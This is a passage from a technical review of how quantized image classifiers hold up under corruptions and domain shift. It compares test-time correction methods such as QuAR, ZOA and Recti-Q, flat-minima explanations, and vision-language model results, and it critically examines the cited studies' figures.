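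Merging half the layers lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10-C only from 78.9% to 78.7%, while merging all of them lowered it to 75.7%. The drop from merging half was larger on ImageNet-C, from 37.4% to 36.1%, and merging all the layers lowered accuracy to 34.3%. On a Raspberry Pi Zero 2W, a small single-board computer, processing one image took 0.184 seconds without merging, 0.118 seconds with half the layers merged and 0.065 seconds with all of them merged.

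### Correcting activations before the quantizer

Vision transformers use LayerNorm instead of batch normalization. LayerNorm stores no mean or spread for individual channels, so there is nothing to re-estimate. QuAR (Quantizer-Aligned Recalibration), a method by Cha and colleagues, therefore collects these statistics itself. It corrects each channel just before the activation quantizer and leaves the weights and ranges unchanged.

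1. Before deployment, the developer runs 12,800 clean, unlabelled images through the quantized network. At each of the 16 quantizers in the last four blocks, the software records the mean μₛ and standard deviation σₛ of every channel.
2. In use, the device keeps running estimates μₜ and σₜ for the same channels. They start at the clean values.
3. Before each of these quantizers, the device replaces an activation x with

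   x̂ = (1 − λ) × x + λ × [(x − μₜ) × σₛ / σₜ + μₛ]

   where λ = 0.5. The ratio σₛ / σₜ can't leave the interval from 1/3 to 3, so a nearly constant channel can't cause a huge correction.
4. The frozen quantizer rounds x̂ as usual. The device then updates μₜ and σₜ from the batch it has just corrected, giving all batches so far equal weight.
5. At the input to the classifier, the device applies the same formula with λ = 1, and it updates the estimates before correcting.

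Suppose a channel has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.6 on clean images, and fog changes these to 0.4 and 0.8. A full correction turns an activation of 1.2 into (1.2 − 0.4) × 2 + 0 = 1.6. The half-strength correction gives 1.4, and the channel ends up with a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 1.2, halfway back to the clean values.

The table gives accuracy on ImageNet-C at severity 5. The last two columns show the gain when only one part of the correction is active.

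| ViT-B | Without QuAR | With QuAR | Gain | Last four blocks only | Classifier input only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 55.6% | about 59.4% | 3.8 | | |
| W8A8 | 54.36% | 60.44% | 6.08 | 4.75 | 3.74 |
| W6A6 | 47.68% | 54.35% | 6.67 | 5.74 | 3.52 |
| W4A4 | 47.30% | 53.58% | 6.28 | 5.57 | 2.91 |
| W3A3 | 28.35% | 35.98% | 7.63 | 6.95 | 3.08 |

Correction raises the full-precision network by 3.8 points, so more than half of the gain at W8A8, and half of the gain at W3A3, is unrelated to quantization. The rest of the gain is between 2.3 and 3.8 points, depending on bit width. Not all of it can be repair of quantization damage, because quantization had lowered the W8A8 network by only 1.2 points, and the corrected 8-bit network ends about a point above the corrected full-precision one. At W3A3, quantization had caused a loss of 27.2 points, and a gap of about 23.4 remains after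 correction. QuAR therefore makes a 3-bit network noticeably better but does not make it robust.

The gains also vary by corruption. At W6A6, accuracy rises by 15.9 points under elastic distortion and 10.8 under low contrast, but by only 2.6 under Gaussian noise. Accuracy on clean images changes by at most 0.42 points at any bit-width.

Cha and colleagues chose λ on the ImageNet-C corruptions themselves, which could have inflated the results. With the same settings, the gains on ten other synthetic corruptions were still between 5.4 and 8.3 points. On the artistic renditions in ImageNet-R, the gains were only 0.7 to 1.4 points, and several rival methods did slightly better.

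### Where and how strongly to correct

A correction works better before rounding than after it because rounding discards information. On the W3A3 network, the same formula gives 35.30% accuracy when applied before rounding and 27.98% when applied after, which is below the uncorrected accuracy. At W8A8 the scores are 59.11% and 57.96%. FORGE also corrects values that the chip has already rounded, so it probably loses little accuracy this way at 8 bits and would lose more at lower precision.

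The block matters even more. Cha and colleagues applied the half-strength correction to different groups of blocks, without the step at the classifier input:

| ViT-B, corrupted accuracy | W8A8 | W6A6 | W3A3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 54.36% | 47.68% | 28.35% |
| First four blocks | 37.13% | 32.12% | 21.03% |
| Middle four blocks | 49.88% | 43.29% | 26.27% |
| Last four blocks | 59.11% | 53.42% | 35.30% |
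| All 12 blocks | 32.64% | 31.93% | 22.47% |

They attribute the collapse to errors in an early correction, which many later quantizers compound. Later layers do amplify early disturbances, but rounding is unlikely to be the main cause, because the 8-bit network, which rounds most finely, loses 17 points when the first four blocks are corrected, compared with 7 for the 3-bit network. The correction may instead erase information that later blocks need.

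In the convolutional networks of Dong and colleagues, by contrast, adapting the shallow half worked best. Those networks were trained with per-channel normalization in every layer, so restoring a channel's mean and spread gives the next layer the kind of input it was trained on. ViT-B was trained without this step, which may explain the opposite results, although nobody has tested this directly.

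Full-strength correction is also worse than half-strength correction. At W6A6, accuracy is 53.52% with λ = 1 and 54.35% with λ = 0.5. The estimates μₜ and σₜ contain sampling error, and a full correction passes all of it on to the activations.

The best correction strength, λ, depends on the network. For a W6A6 ResNet-50 with group normalization, which normalizes groups of channels within each image, λ = 0.5 raised accuracy only from 30.12% to 31.40%. Lowering λ to 0.25 gave 33.91%, but Cha and colleagues chose that value using the same test corruptions. Full strength lowered accuracy to 26.54%.

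A ResNet-50 with batch normalization gained more, rising 7.25 points from 17.32% to 24.57%. Re-estimation gave the W8A8 ResNet-50 a much larger gain of 13.3 points, although the bit-widths and test set-ups differ. For a convolutional network that still has its normalization layers, re-estimating their statistics seems the better choice.

### Tuning parameters without backpropagation

QuAR follows a fixed formula and learns only running averages. Gradient descent can adjust parameters more flexibly, but backpropagation needs stored activations and a differentiable network, and integer inference software provides neither. Deng and colleagues' zeroth-order adaptation (ZOA) instead runs the network twice and estimates the gradient from values of the loss, without computing its derivatives.

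The first pass gives the ordinary prediction and a loss L(θ), where θ stands for the adjustable parameters. In the transformers, these are the scales and shifts of LayerNorm layers, about 25,000 numbers in ViT-B. The device then adds a small random disturbance cε to all of them at once and runs the same images again. The estimated gradient for parameter i is

gᵢ = (L(θ + cε) − L(θ)) / (c × εᵢ)

Suppose there are two parameters with a true gradient of (0.5, 0.2), and each εᵢ is randomly 1 or −1. If ε = (1, −1), the loss changes at a rate of 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, and the estimate is (0.3, −0.3), where the second number has the wrong sign. If ε = (1, 1), the rate is 0.7 and the estimate is (0.7, 0.7). The average of the two estimates is (0.5, 0.2), the true gradient. A single step can therefore be badly wrong, so ZOA relies on many small steps to average out the errors.

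The loss needs no labels. It combines the entropy of the predictions, which is low when the network is confident, with the difference between the activation statistics of the incoming images and those of clean images. About 32 clean images are enough to estimate the clean statistics.

ZOA also keeps what it learns about each environment. When the input statistics change sharply, it saves the current parameter changes and starts a new set. From then on, the parameters combine the original values, a weighted mixture of the saved changes, and the new set. The device keeps at most 32 sets, and when it exceeds that limit, it deletes the older of the two most similar sets.

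Deng and colleagues ran each network through the 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C ten times in succession, at severity 5:

| Network | Without ZOA | First round | Tenth round |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, W8A8 | 54.2% | 59.7% | 62.8% |
| ViT-B, W6A6 | 47.7% | 54.3% | 56.3% |
| ViT-B, W4A4 | 48.0% | 52.1% | 53.4% |
| ResNet-50, W8A8 | 18.3% | 32.8% | 35.0% |
| ViM-S, W8A8 | 43.7% | 46.1% | 47.0% |

ViM-S is a small Vision Mamba network, which processes image patches as a sequence without a transformer's attention step. The first-round scores are a fairer guide to performance in use, because by the tenth round each network has already processed every corruption nine times. Without the saved sets, the W8A8 ViT-B scored 60.2% in the tenth round, so reusing them added 2.6 points. On ResNet-50, ZOA scored only 1.2 points higher than plain batch-normalization re-estimation in the first round and used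 twice as many passes.

Cha and colleagues reran ZOA and got lower scores than Deng and colleagues report. Over ten rounds at W6A6, ZOA averaged 52.7% in the rerun, compared with 55.8% in the original results and 53.9% for QuAR in Cha and colleagues' tests. Part of the difference may come from the length of the stream, since the rerun used 5,000 images per corruption, which leaves ZOA fewer steps to average out its errors. When Cha and colleagues used all 50,000 images in single-round tests, ZOA's W6A6 accuracy rose from 51.4% to 52.9%, while QuAR's barely changed. QuAR's advantage is therefore clearest on short streams, and it is unclear which method is more accurate on long ones.

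### A small adapter trained on clean images

Recti-Q, the method of Yaghoubi Araghi and colleagues, requires no adaptation on the device. The developer trains a small addition to the classifier on clean, labelled images and sends it to the deployed network. If u is the vector of features just before the final layer and W is that layer's quantized weight matrix, the new class scores are

z = (W + (α / r) × B × A) × u

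Training changes only A and B, while the quantized network stays frozen. For DeiT-S, u has 384 entries and ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so with r = 64 the matrix A is 64 by 384 and B is 1,000 by 64. Together they have about 89,000 numbers, or 0.34 megabytes. B starts at zero, so training begins from the unmodified quantized network. The method trains for five passes over 5% of the ImageNet training set, about 64,000 images. It can also train the adapter to match the full-precision network's predictions.

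The table shows how much of the accuracy lost to 4-bit weights the adapter recovers for DeiT-S at severity 5:

| Corruption | Lost to quantization | Recovered | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast | 5.62 | 2.68 | 48% |
| Gaussian noise | 4.30 | 0.42 | 10% |
| Shot noise | 4.06 | 0.37 | 9% |
| Impulse noise | 3.90 | 0.27 | 7% |

The adapter recovers half the loss for contrast and very little for noise. A linear change to the classifier can change how the network uses the features, but it can't restore information that quantization has removed from them. With 3-bit weights, the adapter raises mean accuracy over these four corruptions from 12.05% to 14.24%, recovering a tenth of the loss. With 2-bit weights, accuracy goes from 0.21% to 0.33%, which is still too low to be useful.

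On PACS, the quantized network with the adapter sometimes does better than the full-precision network. DeiT-T lost 1.36 points on cartoons when quantized, and the adapter added 1.62. Because the gain is larger than the loss, it can't come only from repairing quantization error, so training the classifier a little further must help by itself. Yaghoubi Araghi and colleagues did not add the same adapter to a full-precision network, which would have separated the two effects.

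The ResNet-50 result has the same problem more severely. Under impulse noise, the adapter added 7.37 points to a network that had lost only 0.15 to quantization. Quantization also shrank the network by only 6.77 megabytes, which the final layer alone can account for. Its 2,048 × 1,000 weights take up 7.8 megabytes at 32 bits and about 1 at 4 bits, a saving of 6.8. The software therefore seems to have quantized the final layer and left all the convolutions in full precision. On PACS, where the final layer has only seven classes, the size did not change. The 7.37-point gain comes from retraining the classifier of an almost unquantized network and is not evidence that Recti-Q repairs quantization damage in convolutional networks.

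### Data, time and memory

The methods differ in what they require before deployment and on the device. The overhead measurements come from different hardware, so each figure is relative to the same network without correction.

| Method | Data before deployment | Data in use | Extra time | Extra memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic ranges | None | Current input | A scan of each layer's output | Unrounded outputs of a layer |
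| FORGE | None beyond the training statistics | Unlabelled stream | 21.9 ms per image | About 12 KB |
| QuAR | 12,800 clean images, unlabelled | Unlabelled stream | 10% | 0.17 MB |
| ZOA | About 32 clean images, unlabelled | Unlabelled stream | About 100% | About 2 MB |
| Recti-Q, DeiT-S | About 64,000 clean images, labelled | None | Negligible | 0.34 MB |

QuAR also works with 512 clean images instead of 12,800, though its W6A6 accuracy falls by about 1.5 points. Its time and memory figures come from graphics processors. Cha and colleagues have not built a version for integer-only hardware, where the extra multiplication for each activation could add more overhead.

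Recti-Q suits a device that can't keep running statistics, but it can't respond to the particular corruption the device encounters. Methods that track the input stream can respond after a delay. At W6A6, QuAR reaches 51.1% accuracy on the first batch of 64 images after the corruption changes and 53.3% over the first five batches, compared with 54.35% over the whole stream. Most of these tests also reset the method whenever the corruption changed, but a deployed device would have to detect the change itself. When Cha and colleagues removed the resets and let older batches fade from the running averages, accuracy averaged 53.9% over ten rounds.

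Backpropagation can recover more accuracy where the hardware allows it. Cha and colleagues simulated gradients for the W6A6 ViT-B with the straight-through estimator and tested SPA, which trains the network to give consistent predictions for an image and altered versions of it. SPA reached 59.1% accuracy, nearly 5 points above QuAR, but needed 23 gigabytes of memory and five times the usual time per image. It was also less stable when the images arrived almost sorted by class. Its accuracy then ranged from 47.9% to 56.1% across three runs and averaged 52.6%, while QuAR averaged 54.7%.

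## Flat minima and cases where quantization does not reduce robustness

Several studies report that quantization leaves robustness unchanged or improves it. Most explain this with flat minima, settings of the weights around which the loss (the error that training minimizes) changes little. However, most of these studies used quantization-aware training (QAT), and their explanation applies only partly to post-training quantization.

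### How curvature sets the cost of rounding

As in the derivation of AdaRound, rounding errors d change the loss by approximately

g·d + ½ dᵀHd

The slope g is close to zero after training, so the increase in loss from rounding depends mainly on H, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. Suppose the loss is at a minimum when a weight is 0.55, and rounding changes it to 0.5. If the second derivative there is 200, the loss rises by ½ × 200 × 0.05² = 0.25, but if it is 8, the loss rises by only 0.01.

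For a whole network, suppose the rounding errors are independent and spread evenly around zero over one step of size s. Each error then has a mean square of s²/12, the cross terms average to zero, and the average rise in loss is s²/24 times the trace of H, the sum of its diagonal entries. As in the linear model, each extra bit cuts this rise to about a quarter.

Both the gradient and curvature terms can change on corrupted images. The weights that minimize the loss on clean photographs don't minimize it on foggy ones, so g is no longer zero. A given set of rounding errors can then raise or lower the loss through the gradient term, which may be why quantization sometimes improves accuracy on one corruption and reduces it on another. The curvature may also be larger on foggy images, so a network whose loss is flat on clean data may still be sensitive to rounding on foggy data.

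### Why training with rounding may favour flat regions

QAT computes the loss at the rounded weights, so it penalizes sharp valleys more than ordinary training does. Suppose a sharp valley has a loss of 0.10 and a flat one has a loss of 0.15, with the curvatures of 200 and 8 from the example above. The sharp valley has the lower loss in ordinary training. With a rounding error of 0.05, the losses become 0.35 and 0.16, so the flat valley has the lower loss in QAT.

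AskariHemmat, Jeddi and colleagues (2024), in *QGen*, derive a similar result for a network that predicts a number ŷ and trains on squared error. If the rounding errors average zero and are independent of the network's gradients, the loss with rounding is the ordinary loss plus

E[(d·∇ŷ)²]

where ∇ŷ records how strongly the output responds to each weight. For evenly spread errors, this equals s²/12 times the sum of the squared responses. Rounding therefore acts like a penalty on networks whose output is sensitive to their weights, and fewer bits make the penalty stronger. Javed, Le and Salzmann (2024), in *QT-DoG*, make the argument from curvature and add that very low bit-widths restrict the weights so much that training may miss a good solution.

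Both arguments treat rounding as random noise, but a weight that stays at 0.55 rounds to 0.5 every time. The loss in QAT depends only on the rounded weights, so training could settle on rounded values that work well even though nearby values work badly. Weights that move between levels during training add some randomness, and QDrop adds more by switching activation quantization on and off.

Post-training quantization (PTQ) starts from a finished network, so it cannot steer training toward flat minima. Reconstruction methods can favour flatter settings, but most choose only between the two levels nearest each weight. The flatness of a network after PTQ therefore depends mainly on the original network.

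Flatness might help on new data because images from a different source shift the valleys in the loss. If a valley moves by 0.1 while the weight stays the same, the loss rises by 1.0 in the sharp valley of the example and by 0.04 in the flat one. Some changes to a layer's inputs also act like changes to its weights, as in the explanation for QDrop. This reasoning works best for small shifts, since heavy fog could move a valley far or change its shape. Javed and colleagues acknowledge that flatter minima do not always generalize better.

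### Flatness depends on the scale of the weights

Flatness has no fixed meaning unless the size of the weights is taken into account. In a ReLU network, multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 leaves every prediction unchanged. But it lowers the curvature for the first layer by a factor of 100 and raises it for the second by the same factor. Rescaling can therefore make either layer look flat.

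In this example, the increase in loss from rounding does not change if each layer has its own step size. The first layer's step size s becomes 10 times larger, so s² rises by a factor of 100 and cancels the fall in curvature. A useful measure of flatness should therefore compare the change in each weight with the weight's size.

AskariHemmat and colleagues show how much this matters. In their ResNet-50 for ImageNet, the length of the weight vector (the square root of the sum of the squared weights) is 379 at full precision and about 213 in the quantized versions. They scored sharpness by how large a worst-case change to the weights the network tolerates, first in absolute terms and then relative to each weight. Lower scores mean a flatter network:

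| ResNet-50 on ImageNet | Absolute changes | Changes relative to weight size |
|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 5.07 | 27.75 |
| 8-bit weights | 11.21 | 20.10 |
| 4-bit weights | 258.12 | 19.16 |
| 2-bit weights | 258.72 | 24.05 |

The 4-bit network looks about 50 times sharper than the original by the absolute measure, but flatter when sharpness is measured relative to weight size. AskariHemmat and colleagues suspect that earlier papers reported sharper minima after quantization because they ignored weight size. In their own experiments, most quantized networks are flatter by the relative measure, but a few are not, such as a 4-bit ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10.

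### Smaller loss gaps on ImageNet-C

The same study tested quantized networks on ImageNet-C. AskariHemmat and colleagues fine-tuned three networks for 120 epochs with LSQ, the QAT method that learns the step size, and quantized only the weights. They report the generalization gap, which is the loss on corrupted images minus the loss on the training images. Averaging their figures over the 15 corruptions at severity 5 gives:

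| Mean generalization gap | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 4.55 | 3.86 | 3.95 | 3.88 |
| ResNet-50 | 4.10 | 3.98 | 3.85 | 4.66 |
| MobileNetV2 | 4.42 | 3.92 | 4.37 | 5.10 |

All three networks have a smaller gap at 8 and 4 bits than at full precision, although the difference for MobileNetV2 at 4 bits is tiny. At 2 bits, ResNet-18 still has a smaller gap, but the other two do worse than their full-precision versions. The 2-bit ResNet-50 does especially badly on the three noise corruptions, where its mean gap is 7.9, compared with 5.1 at full precision.

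A smaller gap does not imply higher accuracy, because the gap can also shrink when a network does worse on the training data. AskariHemmat and colleagues also trained 243 small convolutional networks at each precision on CIFAR-100. On ordinary test images, the mean gap fell from 1.48 at full precision to 0.86 at 2 bits. A higher training loss accounted for about three quarters of that fall, and mean test accuracy dropped from 63.5% to 62.1%.

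The loss on corrupted images can also fall when a network becomes less confident in its mistakes. If a network gives the correct class a probability of 0.1%, the loss for that image is 6.9. Raising the probability to 1% cuts the loss to 4.6, but the prediction is still wrong. This could explain part of ResNet-18's improvement under Gaussian noise, where the gap falls from 7.65 to 5.62 at 8 bits.

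A network that ignores its input has the same loss on every set of images with the same mix of classes, so its gap is zero. On corrupted CIFAR-100, the 8-bit MobileNetV1 has a gap of 0.022 to 0.025 for each of the 15 corruptions, compared with 1.86 to 5.85 at full precision. The 8-bit network probably failed to learn, but the paper counts its gaps as improvements.

The comparison also favours the quantized networks because only they got the 120 epochs of fine-tuning. AskariHemmat and colleagues don't report accuracy on ImageNet-C. RobustMQ does, and all 36 of its quantized networks are less accurate there than their originals. The results may not conflict, since RobustMQ quantized activations as well as weights, and a network can have both lower loss and lower accuracy.

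### Quantization-aware training and unseen styles

Domain generalization means training a network on images from several sources and testing it on a source left out of training. Javed and colleagues report gains on such tests when they quantize a ResNet-50's weights during training. They added their method to CORAL, which aligns feature statistics across the training sources, and to MixStyle, which mixes the styles of training images. The table gives their accuracies on unseen styles in PACS and on TerraInc, a set of wildlife photographs from cameras at different locations.

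| | PACS | TerraInc |
|---|---|---|
| CORAL | 85.5% | 47.1% |
| CORAL with weight quantization | 86.9% | 50.6% |
| MixStyle | 85.2% | 44.0% |
| MixStyle with weight quantization | 86.8% | 47.7% |

The quantized networks are 4.6 times smaller, or about 7 bits per weight. Rounding errors are small at that precision, so these results provide little evidence about 3- or 4-bit networks.

Javed and colleagues also measured flatness on PACS as the average rise in loss at random points a fixed distance from the trained weights. The quantized networks were flatter than those from ordinary training and from two methods designed to find flat minima. The distance was the same for all networks regardless of the size of their weights, so the scale problem affects this comparison too.

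Jiang, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *GAQAT*, found large losses instead. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on three PACS styles and then ran QAT at W4A4 with LSQ, with and without SAGM, a method for finding flat minima. SAGM minimizes the loss at the current weights and also at slightly disturbed ones. The table gives average accuracy over the four choices of unseen style:

| ResNet-50 on PACS | Familiar styles | Unseen style | Loss, familiar | Loss, unseen | Extra loss |
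|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 96.42% | 85.29% | | | |
| LSQ | 80.70% | 58.98% | 15.72 | 26.31 | 10.59 |
| LSQ with SAGM | 78.87% | 56.93% | 17.55 | 28.36 | 10.81 |
| GAQAT | 81.86% | 61.33% | 14.56 | 23.96 | 9.40 |

The paper highlights a 28.36-point drop when SAGM is added directly to 4-bit training. But LSQ alone loses 26.31 points, so SAGM accounts for only about 2 points of the drop. The networks also lose about 16 points on familiar styles, a large loss for 4-bit QAT.

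Jiang and colleagues trace SAGM's additional drop to the quantizers' step sizes. The ordinary loss and the flatness loss both push on each step size, and in some layers they push in opposite directions with similar force, so the step size stops improving. GAQAT detects this conflict by measuring how often the ordinary gradient changes sign. If four successive gradients are positive, positive, negative and positive, the sign changes in two of the three pairs, a share of 0.67. When the share over a few hundred training steps drops below about 0.3, the ordinary gradient is pushing steadily in one direction without improving the step size. GAQAT then ignores that gradient for the next few hundred steps and updates the step size with the flatness gradient alone. On unseen styles, this scores 4.4 points higher than LSQ and SAGM together, but still 24 points below the full-precision network.

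A follow-up by Jiang, Meng and colleagues (2025), *Quantization Meets OOD*, tested more bit-widths. Its results suggest that rounding was not the main cause of the accuracy loss. On DomainNet, which has 586,575 images in six styles, LSQ lowered accuracy on unseen styles from 40.95% to 39.14% at 4 bits and to 39.10% at 8 bits. On PACS, LSQ reached 57.40% at 4 bits and 57.38% at 5 bits. If coarse rounding were responsible, the wider formats should have lost much less accuracy.

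The additional training is a plausible alternative explanation to rounding. Jiang and colleagues trained the full-precision network for 5,000 steps on PACS and then ran QAT for 20,000 more. The extra steps may have overfitted the network to the styles it was trained on or disturbed useful features from pre-training. Training the full-precision network for another 20,000 steps would separate this effect from that of rounding.

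At 8 bits on DomainNet, the improved method reaches 41.27%, slightly above full precision. The full-precision network was trained without a flatness objective, so this does not show that quantization helped.

Jiang and colleagues attribute their disagreement with QT-DoG to pre-training. QT-DoG starts from a network trained on labelled ImageNet images, which they argue leaks information about the test styles, while they start from a network pre-trained without labels. When they switched to pre-training with labels, the accuracy of a 4-bit network on unseen PACS paintings rose from 51.07% to 76.51%.

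Pre-training matters, but it doesn't settle the dispute. The 76.51% is still below the 84.62% the label-free network reached on paintings at full precision. In addition, QT-DoG quantized only the weights, to about 7 bits, whereas the follow-up quantized both weights and activations, to between 3 and 8 bits.

### Vision-language models

The studies described so far in this section all used QAT. *Less Precise Can Be More Reliable* (Bouguerra, Montoya et al., 2025) tested eight PTQ methods and eight QAT methods on ten vision-language models, most of them variants of CLIP. These models turn images and captions into vectors, and they classify a photograph by finding the closest caption, such as "a photo of a dog". The study used only 1,000 image-caption pairs for both kinds of quantization, so its QAT is closer to PTQ in its use of data than the QAT in the other studies.

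The evaluation covered four corruptions of CIFAR-10 at severity 3 (Gaussian noise, defocus blur, brightness and contrast) and four sets of ImageNet-style images from other sources, including sketches and artistic renditions. At W8A8, robustness to the synthetic corruptions improved by 8.9% on average. Robustness to the other image sources usually fell slightly.

The 8.9% average gain covers only quantized models that lost less than 2% of their accuracy on unshifted images. Across the whole study, PTQ lost more than 5% of the original accuracy in 44.1% of evaluations and QAT in 25.0%. A developer who chooses a good quantizer might see the gain, but quantization does not generally produce it. The average also combines PTQ and QAT, so it doesn't show how much PTQ alone would gain.

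It is also unclear what the 8.9% measures. The methods section defines a relative change in accuracy, but the figure's caption describes a change in the robustness gap. If accuracy rose by 8.9% from 70%, it would reach 76.2%. If the gap between clean and corrupted accuracy were 10 points and shrank by 8.9%, the gain would be less than one point.

Bouguerra and colleagues explain the pattern by the effect of rounding on the model's internal features. They split the features of the images into independent directions and ranked these by how much the features vary along them. Rounding adds a similar amount of noise to every direction, which largely drowns out the weak directions but not the strong ones. For example, if the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2, a direction with a standard deviation of 2 has 100 times as much signal power as noise power, while one with a standard deviation of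 0.2 has equal signal and noise power.

They argue that the weak directions hold fine detail and the strong ones hold broad shape. A model that relies on shape is less affected when noise covers the detail or blur removes it, so it can become more robust to both. Recognizing sketches and unusual photographs often requires the lost detail, so accuracy on them falls.

This explanation fits their 8-bit results but does not easily extend to other networks. In tests by Cha and colleagues, low precision reduced ViT-B's accuracy, especially under noise, and even the W8A8 version was slightly less accurate than the original on corrupted images.

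Losing detail can also make a model depend more on the background. Bouguerra and colleagues tested this with photographs of animals in usual and unusual surroundings. If a model classifies 80% of the usual photographs and 60% of the unusual ones correctly, it loses a quarter of its accuracy in unusual surroundings. The table gives the increase in this share after quantization, in percentage points:

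| Method | W8A8 | W6A8 | W4A8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple PTQ | 2.6 | 2.8 | 12.5 |
| QAT | 1.6 | 2.1 | 9.1 |
| Rotation with learned step sizes | −0.1 | 0.2 | 4.0 |

The rotation method multiplies the activations by an orthogonal matrix before quantizing them. This spreads a few very large values over many channels, which allows a smaller step size. The method avoids the problem at W8A8 and W6A8, but not with 4-bit weights.

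Pre-training data also affects how well a model tolerates quantization. Among the smaller CLIP models, the one that OpenAI trained on curated image-caption pairs quantized well, while the same architecture trained on LAION, a larger and noisier collection from the web, lost much more accuracy. The larger CLIP models did not show this difference. Bouguerra and colleagues suggest that noisy data uses up a small model's spare capacity, and in support they report a correlation of 0.91 between the damage from PTQ and the damage from deleting random weights. They do not show that pre-training data changes the effect of quantization on noisy or blurred images in the same way.

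### Post-training quantization compared with pruning and distillation

Shen, Edalati and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness to distribution shifts of compressed networks for edge devices*, compared PTQ alone with pruning, which removes the filters with the smallest weights, and distillation, which trains a small network to copy a larger one. They used five ResNets and Office-31, a collection of 4,110 images of 31 kinds of office object, taken from Amazon's website, a webcam and a digital SLR camera. They trained on one source and tested on the others.

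They conclude that static 8-bit PTQ handles the change of source better than pruning or distillation, and recommend it when shrinking the network to a quarter of its original size is enough. Pruning did badly on large networks. Pruned networks with 4.51 million parameters averaged 66.24% on the new sources when they came from ResNet-18, but only 29.86% from ResNet-34 and 20.06% from ResNet-152. The unpruned ResNet-18, with 11.19 million parameters, scored 68.76%, and distilled networks of the same size generally matched or beat it.

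The comparison is uneven because the methods compress by different amounts. Eight-bit PTQ shrinks a network to a quarter of its size, whereas cutting ResNet-152 to 4.51 million parameters removes more than nine tenths of its parameters. Shen and colleagues also retrained the pruned networks on the small Office-31 set, which may have erased features learned from ImageNet. PTQ changes each weight slightly and needs no retraining, so it keeps most of those features. Their result supports choosing 8-bit PTQ over heavy pruning, but it does not show that PTQ makes a network more robust than the original.
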